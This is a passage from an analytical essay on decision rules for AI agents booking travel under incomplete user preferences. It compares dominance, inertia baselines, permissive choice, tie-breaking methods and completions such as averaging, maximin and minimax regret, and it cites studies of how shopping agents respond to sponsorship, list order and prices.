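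Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This can give an agent a reason to undo its own work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back because the vase would have fallen and broken if the agent had never acted. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that the agent may reverse its actions regardless of the harm this causes. For Mira, this baseline would make inertia useless. Suppose staying at home scores (1, 1). After booking Barcelona, the agent would still compare every offer with staying at home. Madrid passes that test, so the agent could exchange Barcelona for Madrid although she doesn't prefer Madrid.

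The third candidate, stepwise inaction, is what would happen if the agent did nothing at this step, given everything it has done so far. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalise one action repeatedly and never penalises inaction. It is the closest of the three to Bewley's rule. But Lindner and colleagues observe that doing nothing is disastrous for an agent driving a car on a highway. Stepwise inaction also lets an agent create its own status quo. If Mira's agent makes a provisional Madrid reservation that turns into a purchase at midnight, doing nothing now means buying Madrid, and inertia then protects Madrid against every other offer.

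*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophes relative to the value that people would attain if nobody deployed the agent. This baseline is useful for bookings too. Without an agent, Mira would probably have booked a trip herself, so if her agent hesitates until everything has sold out, it has left her worse off by doing nothing. But nobody knows which trip she would have booked, so this baseline can show that a delay is harmful but not which booking the agent should protect.

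It seems best to apply inertia only to arrangements that Mira has made or approved, and to score waiting like any other option. If only plain Lisbon will be left tomorrow, waiting scores (10, 2). Booking Lisbon with the voucher tonight dominates waiting, so the agent should rule waiting out, even if it could be described as "doing nothing".

### How dominance weakens as models multiply

Each new model is another test that an option must pass before it can dominate a rival. Suppose an agent scores two options on k models, each model is equally likely to favour either option, and the scores are independent, with no ties. The first option wins on all k models with probability 1/2^k, and so does the second. The chance that one of them dominates the other is therefore

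2 × 1/2^k = 2^(1−k).

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula for problems where a computer searches for good solutions by several criteria at once. With two models the chance is 50 per cent, and with ten it is about 0.2 per cent.

A longer list of options helps, because each option then has more rivals that might dominate it. But dominance rules out fewer options as the number of value models grows. With two independent models, about five out of a hundred offers will survive on average. With ten, each rival has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of dominating a given offer, so more than 90 of the hundred will survive on average. Allmendinger and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. Fewer than 5 per cent of the solutions were undominated with two criteria, about half with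 seven, and more than 99 per cent with twenty.

Real value models are correlated, since nearly every plausible model of Mira gives a higher score to a lower price, a shorter journey and a hotel without bedbugs. Allmendinger and colleagues note that positive correlation between criteria makes dominance more likely, and a simple case shows how much. Suppose that the first option's score minus the second's, on each of k models, is the sum of a part shared by all the models and a part specific to that model, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The first option scores higher on every model exactly when the shared part is larger than every model's own part with its sign reversed. The shared part must then be the largest of k + 1 independent numbers with the same distribution, and the probability of this is 1/(k + 1). The second option has the same chance of scoring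 higher on every model, so the probability of dominance is 2/(k + 1).

| Number of models | Chance of dominance, independent models | Chance of dominance, half-shared verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |

Negative correlation between models makes them agree on fewer pairs. Mira's two models agree on only one of her six pairs, whereas independent models would be expected to agree on half. Negative correlation may be common, because a travel site that has already dropped its worst offers shows customers mostly trade-offs. Adding weighted averages of existing models does not reduce agreement, because it leaves Mira's preferences unchanged.

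### Why Madrid survives, and how a coin toss beats it

Madrid is neither the cheapest trip nor the best for buildings. No single offer dominates it, but a lottery between two offers does. If the agent tosses a fair coin between Lisbon with the voucher and Barcelona, the expected value is (11 + 2)/2 = 6.5 on u1 and (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 on u2, against 5 and 5 for Madrid. Any lottery that gives Lisbon a probability between 1/3 and 5/7, and Barcelona the rest, beats Madrid on both models.

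Schervish and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for sets of probabilities. If the set includes its boundary and all mixtures of its members, and an option is not best on any member, then some lottery over options that are best on some member beats it on every member. Madrid meets the corresponding condition here because it is not best on u1, u2 or any weighted average of them. An agent that adds lotteries to its list before applying dominance will therefore remove Madrid. Adding lotteries brings dominance close to permissive choice, the rule that allows whatever some model ranks first.

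To run this test, the agent needs to know more than the order of the options. If Madrid scored 7 on both models, each model's ranking of the four trips would stay the same, but no lottery between Lisbon and Barcelona would beat Madrid on both. An agent that has learned only how each model orders the trips can't tell these cases apart without asking Mira about lotteries.

Even with the right numbers, the argument supports tossing the coin, not just ruling out Madrid. Mira prefers the toss to Madrid, but she prefers neither Barcelona nor Lisbon to Madrid. An agent that drops Madrid and then books Barcelona because it comes first in the alphabet has not given her the toss she prefers. She may also dislike having a coin decide her holiday. If so, her value models should include that dislike, and the toss may no longer beat Madrid.

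*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) offers a compromise, again for sets of probabilities. It lets the user decide how far an undominated option may be from being the best on some distribution. Madrid comes closest to being best when u1 has 7/16 of the weight, where it falls 1.5 points short. But a limit would be hard to set for Mira because her models have separate scales. Doubling every u2 score would change the shortfall without changing anything she cares about. This problem doesn't arise with several probability distributions and one utility function, because 1.5 points then means the same thing throughout.

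### Who decides which models count

Suppose the designers add a third model that puts most of its weight on avoiding marketing emails. Mira has to sign up for these emails to get the voucher, so the model ranks plain Lisbon above Lisbon with the voucher. This removes the only preference the set gave her, so dominance no longer rules out any option. An extra model can break exact ties, but otherwise it can only remove rankings, and a single model can block a ranking that a thousand others support. Bewley accepts a similar consequence for investors. A person who finds a new investment hard to evaluate is unlikely to make it, because its expected value would have to be positive under every distribution in a large set.

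The effect of adding models depends on the rule the agent follows. Under maximality, more options survive, so the agent has more freedom, whereas under inertia the agent becomes less likely to depart from the status quo. A company that earns a commission on certain hotels could exploit maximality by adding a model on which those hotels do well, so that they always survive. It could exploit inertia by making those hotels the default and adding models that disagree enough that no other option ever replaces them. Leaving a model out can be just as harmful. If Mira hates marketing emails and no model reflects this, the agent will discard the trip she would have wanted.

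One reply is to remove models that have little support, which can let dominance rule out many more options. Suppose the agent keeps only the weighted averages of u1 and u2 that give u1 between 3/8 and 5/8 of the weight. When u1 gets 3/8, Lisbon with the voucher scores 6 and Madrid 5. When it gets 5/8, they score 8 and 5. Lisbon with the voucher now dominates Madrid without any coin toss, and only it and Barcelona remain. The agent still prefers one option to another only when all the remaining models agree, so its preferences can't form a cycle.

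It is hard to decide which models to remove. If the models are guesses about a ranking that Mira already has, the agent can drop those that her behaviour makes improbable. If they represent real conflicts among her concerns, the agent should not drop a model just because it has a low probability, since a concern that rarely matters may still be hers. For example, she may care about steep streets, which are common in Lisbon, only when her knee hurts.

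The other reply is to require a large majority of the models instead of all of them. This stops one eccentric model from blocking a ranking, but it can produce cycles. Suppose three models rank the cities as follows:

- Lisbon, Barcelona, Madrid
- Barcelona, Madrid, Lisbon
- Madrid, Lisbon, Barcelona

Two of the three value models rank Lisbon above Barcelona, two rank Barcelona above Madrid, and two rank Madrid above Lisbon. An agent that removes every option that loses by a two-thirds majority will have nothing left to book. With a higher threshold, cycles can still occur but must include more options. Ten models, for example, can rank ten options in the same rotating pattern, so that every option loses to another by nine to one. To rule out cycles among n options, the agent must require a majority larger than (n − 1)/n, which for a hundred flights means more than 99 per cent. The result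 also depends on how the models are counted, so a designer can change it by adding near-copies of a favourite model.

Trimming is the better reply, provided Mira has a say in it. The agent can look for models that block a ranking almost by themselves and ask her about the concern behind them. For the voucher, it only has to ask whether she minds the emails.

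## Permissive choice: taking any option that some value model ranks first

Dominance leaves Mira's agent free to book Madrid at (5, 5), even though Lisbon with the voucher is the best trip on u1 and Barcelona is the best on u2. Permissive choice is stricter. It lets the agent take an option only if at least one value model ranks it first among everything on offer. If A is the list of available options and U is the model set, the agent may choose anything in

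P(A) = {x in A : for some u in U, u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in A}.

The philosopher Isaac Levi devised the rule for people who are unsure about probabilities. They hold a set of probability distributions and may choose any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one of them. Levi called these options E-admissible. Benavoli and colleagues state the corresponding rule for a set of utility functions. An agent needs this version when the disagreement is about values.

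Mira's agent may therefore book Lisbon with the voucher, which scores 11 on u1, or Barcelona, which scores 10 on u2. It may not book Madrid, because no single model ranks Madrid above both of those trips. Madrid is still undominated, because each of them scores below it on one model.

Exact ties aside, permissive choice and maximality differ only when there are at least three options. If there are two and neither dominates the other, each is ranked first by some value model, so both rules allow either option. Asking people to compare pairs of options, the usual way to collect preference data, therefore can't show which of the two rules a person would want her agent to follow.

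When options tie, the formula can allow a dominated one. Lisbon with eight vouchers dominates Barcelona but only ties with it on u2, so Barcelona is joint first on that model and the formula allows it. The agent should remove dominated options before it applies the formula.

Permissive choice shortens long lists much more than dominance does. With ten independent value models and a hundred offers, dominance leaves more than 90 offers on average. Permissive choice leaves at most ten, one favourite per model, and 9.6 on average. Benavoli and colleagues note that permissive choice is also path-independent, so the agent can still filter offers in batches.

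### Whether mixtures of the models count

The cooking class and the architecture tour together raised Madrid to (7, 7), but it ranks first on neither u1 nor u2. On a mixture that gives u1 a weight of 7/16 and u2 a weight of 9/16, Madrid scores 7, while Lisbon with the voucher and Barcelona both score 6.5. Madrid comes first on every mixture that gives u1 between 3/8 and 1/2 of the weight. The agent may book Madrid if mixtures belong to the model set, but not if the set contains only u1 and u2. The formula in Benavoli and colleagues considers each function separately, so it would exclude Madrid.

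This is awkward because adding every mixture of u1 and u2 doesn't change Mira's preferences. Two agents could agree about which preferences she has and lacks, yet disagree about whether they may book Madrid. Dominance doesn't have this problem. A designer who adopts permissive choice has to decide whether the model set should be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

Levi required his sets of probabilities to be convex. A result about lotteries that Schervish and colleagues proved gives one reason to require the same of value models. If mixtures of value models also count as value models, then (ties aside) permissive choice rules out an option exactly when some lottery over the available options beats it on every model. A coin toss between Lisbon and Barcelona beats Madrid when Madrid scores 5 on both u1 and u2, but no lottery beats Madrid when it scores 7 on both.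 A lottery would need at least a 5/9 chance of Lisbon to match that score on u1, and at most a 3/7 chance to match it on u2. An agent that excluded Madrid at 7 on both could not offer Mira any option or lottery she likes better, yet it could still send her to Barcelona, which u1 ranks last.

The convex version also doesn't depend on how the models are scaled. Doubling every u2 score changes which weights put Madrid first, but some weights still do.

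On the other hand, some mixtures are rankings that nobody would hold. Suppose an agent orders dinner for a guest who may or may not be a strict vegetarian. It scores each dish once for a meat-eater and once for a vegetarian. Steak gets (10, 0), lentil curry gets (0, 10), and a salad with removable bacon bits gets (6, 5). On an even mixture, the salad wins by 5.5 to 5. But the guest is either a meat-eater, who would want the steak, or a strict vegetarian, who would want the curry.

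Convexity causes a similar problem for probabilities. Suppose someone thinks that two coins either both have a 90 per cent chance of landing heads or both have a 10 per cent chance, and that the tosses are independent in either case. An even mixture of these two distributions gives each coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, but it gives two heads a 41 per cent chance instead of the 25 per cent that independence requires. The mixture therefore loses the independence that both distributions share.

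It seems reasonable to count mixtures when the models differ in emphasis but not when they represent distinct commitments. Mira can care about food and buildings in any proportion, so her agent may book Madrid, which scores (7, 7).

### Why a supporting ranking might be enough

The main argument for permissive choice is that an agent wrongs nobody by doing something that one of the principal's permissible rankings supports. If Mira comes home from Barcelona and asks why the trip cost so much, the agent can point to u2, one of her own ways of weighing the options. She could reasonably have booked the same trip herself. The agent could not defend booking Madrid at (5, 5) this way, because Madrid is not the best trip however she weighs price and food against architecture.

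This argument works only if the models are rankings that Mira could reasonably adopt. Suppose instead that they are guesses about a ranking she already has, and that her past bookings make u1 99 per cent likely. Permissive choice would still let the agent book Barcelona, because one model ranks it first. Mira could fairly complain that the agent had staked her holiday on a one per cent chance. If she is still forming a view, the agent may book a trip that she would have decided against a week later.

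Permissive choice can also give people other than the principal grounds for complaint. Suppose a father has no preference about which of his two children gets the larger share of a gift, and his agent always acts on the ranking that favours the elder. The father may have no complaint, since he could hold that ranking, but the younger child does. A supporting ranking justifies the act to the principal but doesn't affect other people's claims.

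Even for Mira, the argument applies only to a single booking. A series of bookings can leave her worse off on every model, even if each booking ranks first on at least one model.

### What the rule leaves open

Permissive choice determines which trips the agent may book, but not which one it should book. This is partly appropriate, because if Mira's preferences favour neither Lisbon nor Barcelona, a rule that picked one would have to rely on something other than her preferences. But the agent still needs a method for choosing between the two, and whoever designs that method decides which trip Mira takes.

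The rule also takes no account of stakes. If every score were a thousand times larger, the same options would be permissible. Wang finds picking, which means selecting an option without preferring it, entirely appropriate for Lisbon and Barcelona. He thinks a coin toss would be out of place for Sartre's student, who is under pressure to go on deliberating until he prefers one course. (Whether an AI agent could do this on someone's behalf depends on how far it resembles a human adviser.)

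Wang also describes a study of how to distribute donated livers in the United States. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies that trade off aims such as reducing total deaths and reducing regional differences in access. They ruled out the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. An agent that followed permissive choice could adopt any policy that ranked first under some reasonable weighing of those aims, but few patients would accept a policy chosen that way. Designers can limit this problem by letting an agent pick only when little is at stake, for instance when the trip costs less than an amount Mira has set.

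Another objection is that companies could exploit this latitude for profit. A travel company that earns more from trips to Barcelona could have its agent book Barcelona for every customer who is torn between it and another destination. In each case the company could cite a ranking that the customer might reasonably hold, so no single customer could show that it had done anything wrong.

Companies would probably succeed if they tried this. The newsletter The Commonplace (2026) summarises two preregistered experiments by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, with 2,012 participants in all. Conversational agents steered people towards sponsored products at nearly three times the rate of traditional search. Few people noticed, and simple "Sponsored" labels made no meaningful difference. The experimenters chose the sponsored products at random, so there is no reason to think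 those products were better than the rest.

Sellers can also take advantage of the freedom this rule gives an agent. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of a marketing cue, such as an endorsement, on a shopping agent by the price cut that would raise the chance of a sale by the same amount. That price cut might be a few cents or a large fraction of the product's price. Cues probably have more effect where a person's preferences have gaps, because there is no preference for the cue to outweigh. For example, a small voucher may well decide whether Mira's agent picks Lisbon or Barcelona, even though it doesn't settle the choice for Mira.

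### Ways of picking

The agent could pick at random, follow a fixed tie-break, or go by what Mira has done in the past.

If the agent picks at random, Mira can't predict the booking, but she can know the odds. Known odds also let an auditor detect steering. Suppose the agent claims to toss a fair coin for each of a hundred customers torn between the two cities. The chance that a fair coin would send 70 or more of them to Barcelona is about 1 in 25,000. An auditor who found 70 such bookings would have strong evidence against the claim, even though each booking looked fine by itself.

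"At random" can mean several things, however. The table shows the odds for each trip when Madrid scores (7, 7).

| How the agent draws | Lisbon with voucher | Barcelona | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three trips, with equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| u1 or u2, with equal chances | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A weight for u1, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| The same, after doubling every u2 score | 33% | 55% | 12% |

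Drawing a weight at random gives every mixture a chance, but the result depends on how the scores are scaled. Doubling the u2 scores makes Barcelona the most likely trip instead of Lisbon, even though nothing about Mira has changed. Drawing among the trips avoids this problem, but a seller could list the same Barcelona weekend under three names and get three chances, so the agent would have to merge duplicates first.

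One fixed tie-break is to book the cheapest permissible trip. Mira can predict the result, and anyone can check it by running the rule again. But whenever she is torn between these two cities, the agent will book Lisbon because it is cheaper, so her interest in architecture will never decide the choice. The rule in effect ranks price above her other concerns whenever there is a tie. An arbitrary tie-break, such as alphabetical order, is fairer to her concerns but gives sellers a reason to rename their hotels so that they come first.

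A fixed rule is also harder on sellers when many customers share an agent. Thousands of people choosing for themselves will spread their business around, whereas one rule sends all the torn customers to the same seller. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) draws a similar contrast between judges and AI systems. Legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, which leaves time for review and correction. An AI system can repeat the same discretionary judgement across millions of interactions as soon as its developers release it.

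A tie-break doesn't have to favour the same concern each time. The agent could alternate between food trips and architecture trips. Mira could predict this as easily as any other fixed rule, and it would serve both of her concerns over time.

Following Mira's past habits seems more personal, and the bookings would seldom surprise her. But a habit may have begun by accident, perhaps because Lisbon was sold out the first time. It also grows stronger if the agent learns from its own picks. Suppose Mira has been to Lisbon and Barcelona once each, and the agent books each city with a probability equal to its share of all her trips so far, including those the agent picked. After ten more bookings, all 11 possible splits between the cities are equally likely, so the chance that all ten go to the same city is 2 in 11, or 18 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for a fair coin. To avoid this, the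 agent should count only the trips Mira chose herself. It should also record which trips it picked, or a later system that learns from her booking history will treat them as her preferences.

Mira may not care which city she visits but still care how the agent decides, since people differ in how much they like surprises. The agent can ask her once whether it should toss a coin, alternate or take the cheaper trip, and then use her answer whenever it meets a minor gap in her preferences.

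### What current systems do with the latitude

The people who produce training data have some of the latitude. Buyl and colleagues studied two datasets in which human annotators had marked which of two AI responses was better or safer. They had GPT-4o judge each pair separately on 21 principles. If at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, they called it a consensus. This is dominance with principles in place of value models, and it leaves an annotator no latitude. If the principles conflicted, the annotator could reasonably choose either response.

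The 21 principles conflicted on only 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs, presumably because most principles had no bearing on most pairs. On the other pairs, the principles either agreed or favoured neither response.

Where there was a consensus among the principles, annotators chose the other response in 28.9 per cent of cases in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and in 14.4 per cent in Peking University's Safe-RLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but some of them may have had good reasons. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers borrowed one from another project, and an annotator may have cared about something that isn't on it. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. Similarly, an auditor who checked Mira's bookings against an incomplete set of value models could wrongly reject a trip as dominated when it served a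 concern that the set left out.

Two reward models trained on these annotations, which learn from human choices how to score responses, went against the consensus about as often as people did or somewhat less. But when the researchers used such a reward model to train Llama-3 8B, a small language model, it went against the consensus 67 per cent of the time on the Anthropic data and 50 per cent on the other, almost the same rates as before this training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, at 9 and 7 per cent. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current ones do.

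Buyl and colleagues also measure how often an annotator sides with one principle when it conflicts with another. The same measure applied to a booking agent could show, for instance, that the agent favors price over architecture in nine out of ten bookings for customers torn between the two, which no single booking would reveal.

A shopping agent that isn't given a tie-break in effect gets one from its underlying language model. For Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, a practitioner ran six product searches in October 2026 and gave the same 20 results from each to three Claude models. The request contained only the search words, with no budget or tastes, and each model chose 50 times. The three models never all agreed on a product. For coffee beans, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times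 out of 50 and explained that it was the safest choice for someone with no stated preferences. This was one person's informal test, but 48 out of 50 is close to a fixed tie-break, and the shopper can't foresee it without knowing which model her agent runs on.

The order of the list can also act as a tie-break. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models. The models were less likely to inspect products lower down the list, and least likely to inspect those in the middle. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort, so Mira's destination may depend on a reasoning setting she has never seen. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports similar sensitivity to order, ratings, prices and nudges in a simulated online shop.

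Stating a preference explicitly can greatly change what an agent chooses. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), three AI models looked at pictures of shop shelves and chose a product. They read the price correctly on at least 99 per cent of the shelves, but they chose by product rather than price unless the shopper's profile mentioned a budget. With a budget, all three chose a product less often as its price rose from 0.8 to 1.25 times the list price. Two of them responded about as strongly as buyers do in published sales studies, where sales fall by about 2.6 per cent when the price rises by 1 per cent. But in a test with two identical packs at different prices, one model chose the more expensive pack in about 41 per cent of the choices between them, which no value model that gives any weight to price could support.

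Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University have also tested what happens when information has a price. Market Business News reports the results of their working paper, which they revised in October 2026 and which has not been peer reviewed. Eight language models chose between coffee products in a simulated shop, where they had to request each product detail separately. Some had a goal that clearly specified the lowest price per weight, while others had a vaguer one. In some sessions, each request also cost a simulated $10. The table shows how often, on average, the models chose the product with the lowest unit price.

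| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

The wording of the goal made a difference of 54 percentage points when inspection had a cost, but hardly mattered when inspection was free. Under the vague goal, the models often stopped requesting the package weight and the cents in the price. Because the separate field for cents is artificial, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, and the models could still leave out the weight. Results differed between models, and the experiment can't show how often real shoppers get poor recommendations.

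The fall to 29 per cent may not be a fault, because a shopper with a vague goal may not want the cheapest coffee per kilo. *Paying to Know* (2026), a position paper on markets for product information, recommends that an agent stop buying facts once the next one is worth less than its price. Most people could save less than $10 by learning the weight of a bag of coffee, so if the shopper had to pay the $10, the models that kept inspecting under the specific goal may have served her worse than those that stopped. *ai agents are sensitive to nudges* found in experiments that language models sometimes pay too much for information and sometimes ignore information they already have.

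The McGill result does show a practical limit on permissive choice. If a value model ranks coffees by price per kilo, an agent that hasn't looked up the weights can't tell which coffee that model ranks first. It may then buy a coffee that no value model ranks first, even while trying to follow the rule. Before picking, an agent should check that it has the facts each value model depends on, or at least tell the shopper which facts it chose not to look up.

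## Rules that close the gaps: averages, worst cases and regret

Permissive choice leaves Mira's agent with two trips and no way to decide between them. A completion fills this gap by replacing the model set with a single ranking that orders every pair of trips, or ties them exactly, even where Mira has no preference. There are three main ways to build a completion.

- Averaging gives each value model a weight and ranks options by their weighted average score.
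- The worst-case rule, also called maximin, ranks an option by its lowest score on any model.
- Minimax regret looks at how far an option falls short of the best available option on each model. It picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

In symbols, the largest regret of option x from a list A is

R(x) = max over u in U of [ (max over y in A of u(y)) − u(x) ].

With equal weights, Mira's trips come out as follows.

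| Option | u1, u2 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 10, 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Lisbon with voucher | 11, 3 | **7** | 3 | 7 |
| Barcelona | 2, 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Madrid | 5, 5 | 5 | **5** | **6** |

Averaging books Lisbon with the voucher. The two cautious rules book Madrid, which averaging puts last.

All three rules rank the voucher trip above plain Lisbon, which is the one preference Mira has. But the cautious rules can rank an option equally with one that dominates it. For example, a Barcelona weekend with a better guide, at (2, 11), has the same worst case as the ordinary Barcelona weekend. So the agent should remove dominated options before it applies either cautious rule.

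Developers usually build a reward model by training one model on everybody's pooled answers, which differs from averaging separate value models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) recounts that, under pooling, the best-fitting linear reward can score one response above another even when every person prefers the other. Hollender and Kraiczy extended this result this year. Averaging value models with positive weights can't reverse a unanimous preference in this way.

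### Whether Madrid is a fair compromise

No value model or mixture of u1 and u2 ranks Madrid first. Whether this is a serious objection to the cautious rules depends on why there are several models. In the example of the dinner guest who may or may not be a strict vegetarian, all three completions choose the salad with removable bacon over the steak and the curry. A host who can't ask should serve the salad, even though either kind of guest would have preferred another dish.

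Mira's case is different if her preferences have a true gap. She won't discover on arrival that u1 or u2 was the right model of her preferences, so there is nothing to hedge against. The case for Madrid must then be that it partly satisfies each of her concerns. Some people want that from a weekend, while others would find both the food and the buildings mediocre. But a coin toss between the other two cities beats Madrid on both models, so I can't see who would endorse choosing Madrid.

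Averaging has the opposite weakness. Suppose a very cheap trip scores 20 on u1 and −4 on u2, perhaps because the hotel is two hours from any notable building. Its average of 8 beats everything on Mira's list. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticizes adding up rewards for the same reason, since many slightly positive scores can hide one that is critically low. It proposes setting a threshold for each reward, penalizing scores below it heavily and giving little credit for further gains above it. The worst-case rule goes much further and ignores gains altogether, so it would choose Madrid even if the voucher trip scored 1,000 on u1 and still 3 on u2.

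### Tripling one model's scores

Multiplying every u2 score by 3 changes nothing about Mira's preferences, but all three completions now give a different answer.

| Option | u1, tripled u2 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 10, 6 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Lisbon with voucher | 11, 9 | 10 | **9** | 21 |
| Barcelona | 2, 30 | **16** | 2 | **9** |
| Madrid | 5, 15 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

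The averaging and regret rules now select Barcelona, and the worst-case rule now selects Lisbon with the voucher. Dominance still removes only Lisbon without the voucher. Permissive choice still allows both Barcelona and Lisbon with the voucher, because the highest-ranked option under each model is unchanged.

Larger u2 scores give u2 more influence on an average. Tripling them has exactly the same effect as tripling u2's weight, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone has fixed the scales. Under the worst-case rule, larger scores give u2 less influence, because a model with high scores seldom has the lowest score. *MPO* (2025), which presents a way to combine language models already trained on separate objectives, calls normalising the rewards "particularly crucial" when developers use this rule. The worst-case rule also depends on where each scale has its zero. Adding 7 to every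 u2 score would make an agent using this rule book the voucher trip, but it would not change the choice under averages or regret, which depend only on differences between scores.

More data about Mira's choices, even choices between lotteries, wouldn't show how a point on u1 compares with a point on u2. She prefers one option to another only when both models agree, and rescaling the models doesn't change where they agree. A designer might propose the voucher as a common unit, since it adds one point on each model. This would undo the tripling, but it assumes that the voucher matters equally for both of her concerns.

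### Putting the models on a common scale

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare different people's utilities, and philosophers face it when they weigh moral theories they are unsure about. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines solutions that rescale the functions so that some measure of spread is the same for all of them. The paper tentatively suggests, in a footnote, that the approach might also work for incommensurable goods. The table applies six such measures to Mira's four trips.

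| What the method makes equal | One u2 point equals | Averaging books | Regret books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score minus worst | 1.13 u1 points | Lisbon with voucher | Madrid |
| Best score minus mean | 0.80 | Lisbon with voucher | Lisbon with voucher |
| Mean score minus worst | 1.67 | Barcelona | Madrid |
| Variance | 1.19 | Lisbon with voucher | Madrid |
| Mean distance from the median | 1.40 | Barcelona | Madrid |
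| Mean distance between two options | 1.23 | Lisbon with voucher | Madrid |

Averaging recommends a different city once a u2 point is worth more than 9/7 (about 1.29) u1 points. Some of the methods put the value of a u2 point above that threshold and others put it below, and Mira's views on food and buildings don't determine which method to use.

*Statistical normalization methods* favours normalizing by variance, arguing that it best gives every theory or person an equal say. The paper derives this method from two ways of making "equal say" precise, and each of the other methods it defends from only one. Even if the derivations succeed, it isn't obvious that they apply here, because two value models of one woman don't have the claim to an equal hearing that people have. An earlier online essay on the same research programme, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, reports that the search for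 a method produced no clear winner.

The agent's choice can also depend on which other offers are listed. Suppose a seller adds a Barcelona suite that is the same trip at a higher price and scores (0, 10). If the agent equalises the gap between best and worst scores, the suite widens u1's range from 9 to 11, so each u1 point counts for less. When the agent averages, it then books the ordinary Barcelona trip instead of Lisbon. Removing dominated offers first prevents this, but a suite with a slightly better view, scoring (0, 10.1), would not be dominated and would have the same effect.

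Regret depends on which options are on the list, even without normalisation. Adding a cheap weekend in Naples at (13, 1) raises Madrid's largest regret from 6 to 8, while that of the Lisbon voucher trip stays at 7. The agent therefore switches from Madrid to Lisbon, even though it doesn't book Naples.

Rescaling separately for every list can also make an agent's choices cyclical. When a list has only two trips, each model has one gap between its scores, and any of these methods makes that gap the same size for every model. Averaging then becomes a majority vote. If three models rank three cities ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that every method of this type gives cyclical advice in some cases. *DARC* (2026) nevertheless uses one to help a language model choose among candidate responses. It takes each reward model's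 scores for the responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The alternative is to normalise once, across all the choices a person might ever face, but Mira's agent would then need to estimate how likely she is to face each possible list of trips.

Some completions avoid the problem of units. The Nash bargaining solution, which economists use to divide gains between two parties, multiplies together each option's gains over a fallback. If staying at home is the fallback and scores (1, 1), the voucher trip gets (11 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 20, Madrid gets 16, and Barcelona and plain Lisbon get 9 each. Tripling all the u2 scores, including the one for staying at home, triples every product, so the ranking stays the same. But the result now depends heavily on the fallback. With a fallback of (2, 2.5), Madrid beats the voucher trip by 7.5 to 4.5.

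### From a unanimous ranking to a complete one

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives a less arbitrary basis for completing preferences with the worst-case rule, though it deals with sets of probabilities instead of sets of values. It calls a choice objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. Objective rationality leaves gaps that subjective rationality has to fill, because she must eventually choose something.

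Suppose Mira must choose between a walking tour of Lisbon, worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, and a museum, worth 5 in any weather. Reputable forecasts of the chance of a dry day range from 30 to 80 per cent, so the tour's expected value lies between 3 and 8. Neither option has the higher expected value on every forecast, so objective rationality does not rank them.

Gilboa and colleagues connect the two rankings with two conditions. Consistency requires the complete ranking to keep every preference in the incomplete one. Caution requires her to take a sure thing over an uncertain option unless the uncertain one is at least as good on every probability in the set. Together these conditions fix the tour's value at exactly 3:

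1. If she valued the tour at 4, she would prefer it to a sure 3.5. But on the gloomiest forecast the tour is worth only 3, so Caution forbids this.
2. If she valued it at 2, she would prefer a sure 2.5 to the tour. But the tour is worth at least 3 on every forecast, so Consistency forbids this.

So she goes to the museum. Under some standard conditions on the two rankings, Consistency and Caution both hold exactly when the incomplete ranking compares options by unanimity across a set of probabilities and the complete ranking compares them by their worst case over the same set.

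The result depends almost entirely on Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues concede is extreme. Without it, the decision maker may apply the worst-case rule to only some of the probabilities in the set. If her complete ranking must also satisfy independence, the axiom of expected utility theory about mixing lotteries, she must use a single distribution from the set. The counterpart for values is averaging, which uses a single mixture of the models.

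Consistency carries over easily to sets of values, since any completion should keep what all the value models agree on, but caution is harder to carry over. Gilboa and colleagues assume that the chooser can rank every outcome once she knows it will happen, so one utility function scores the tour and the museum on every forecast. Mira, by contrast, knows what each trip will bring but can't rank the trips. A counterpart to the museum would be an option with the same value on every value model, but there is none, because a 5 on u1 can't be compared with a 5 on u2.

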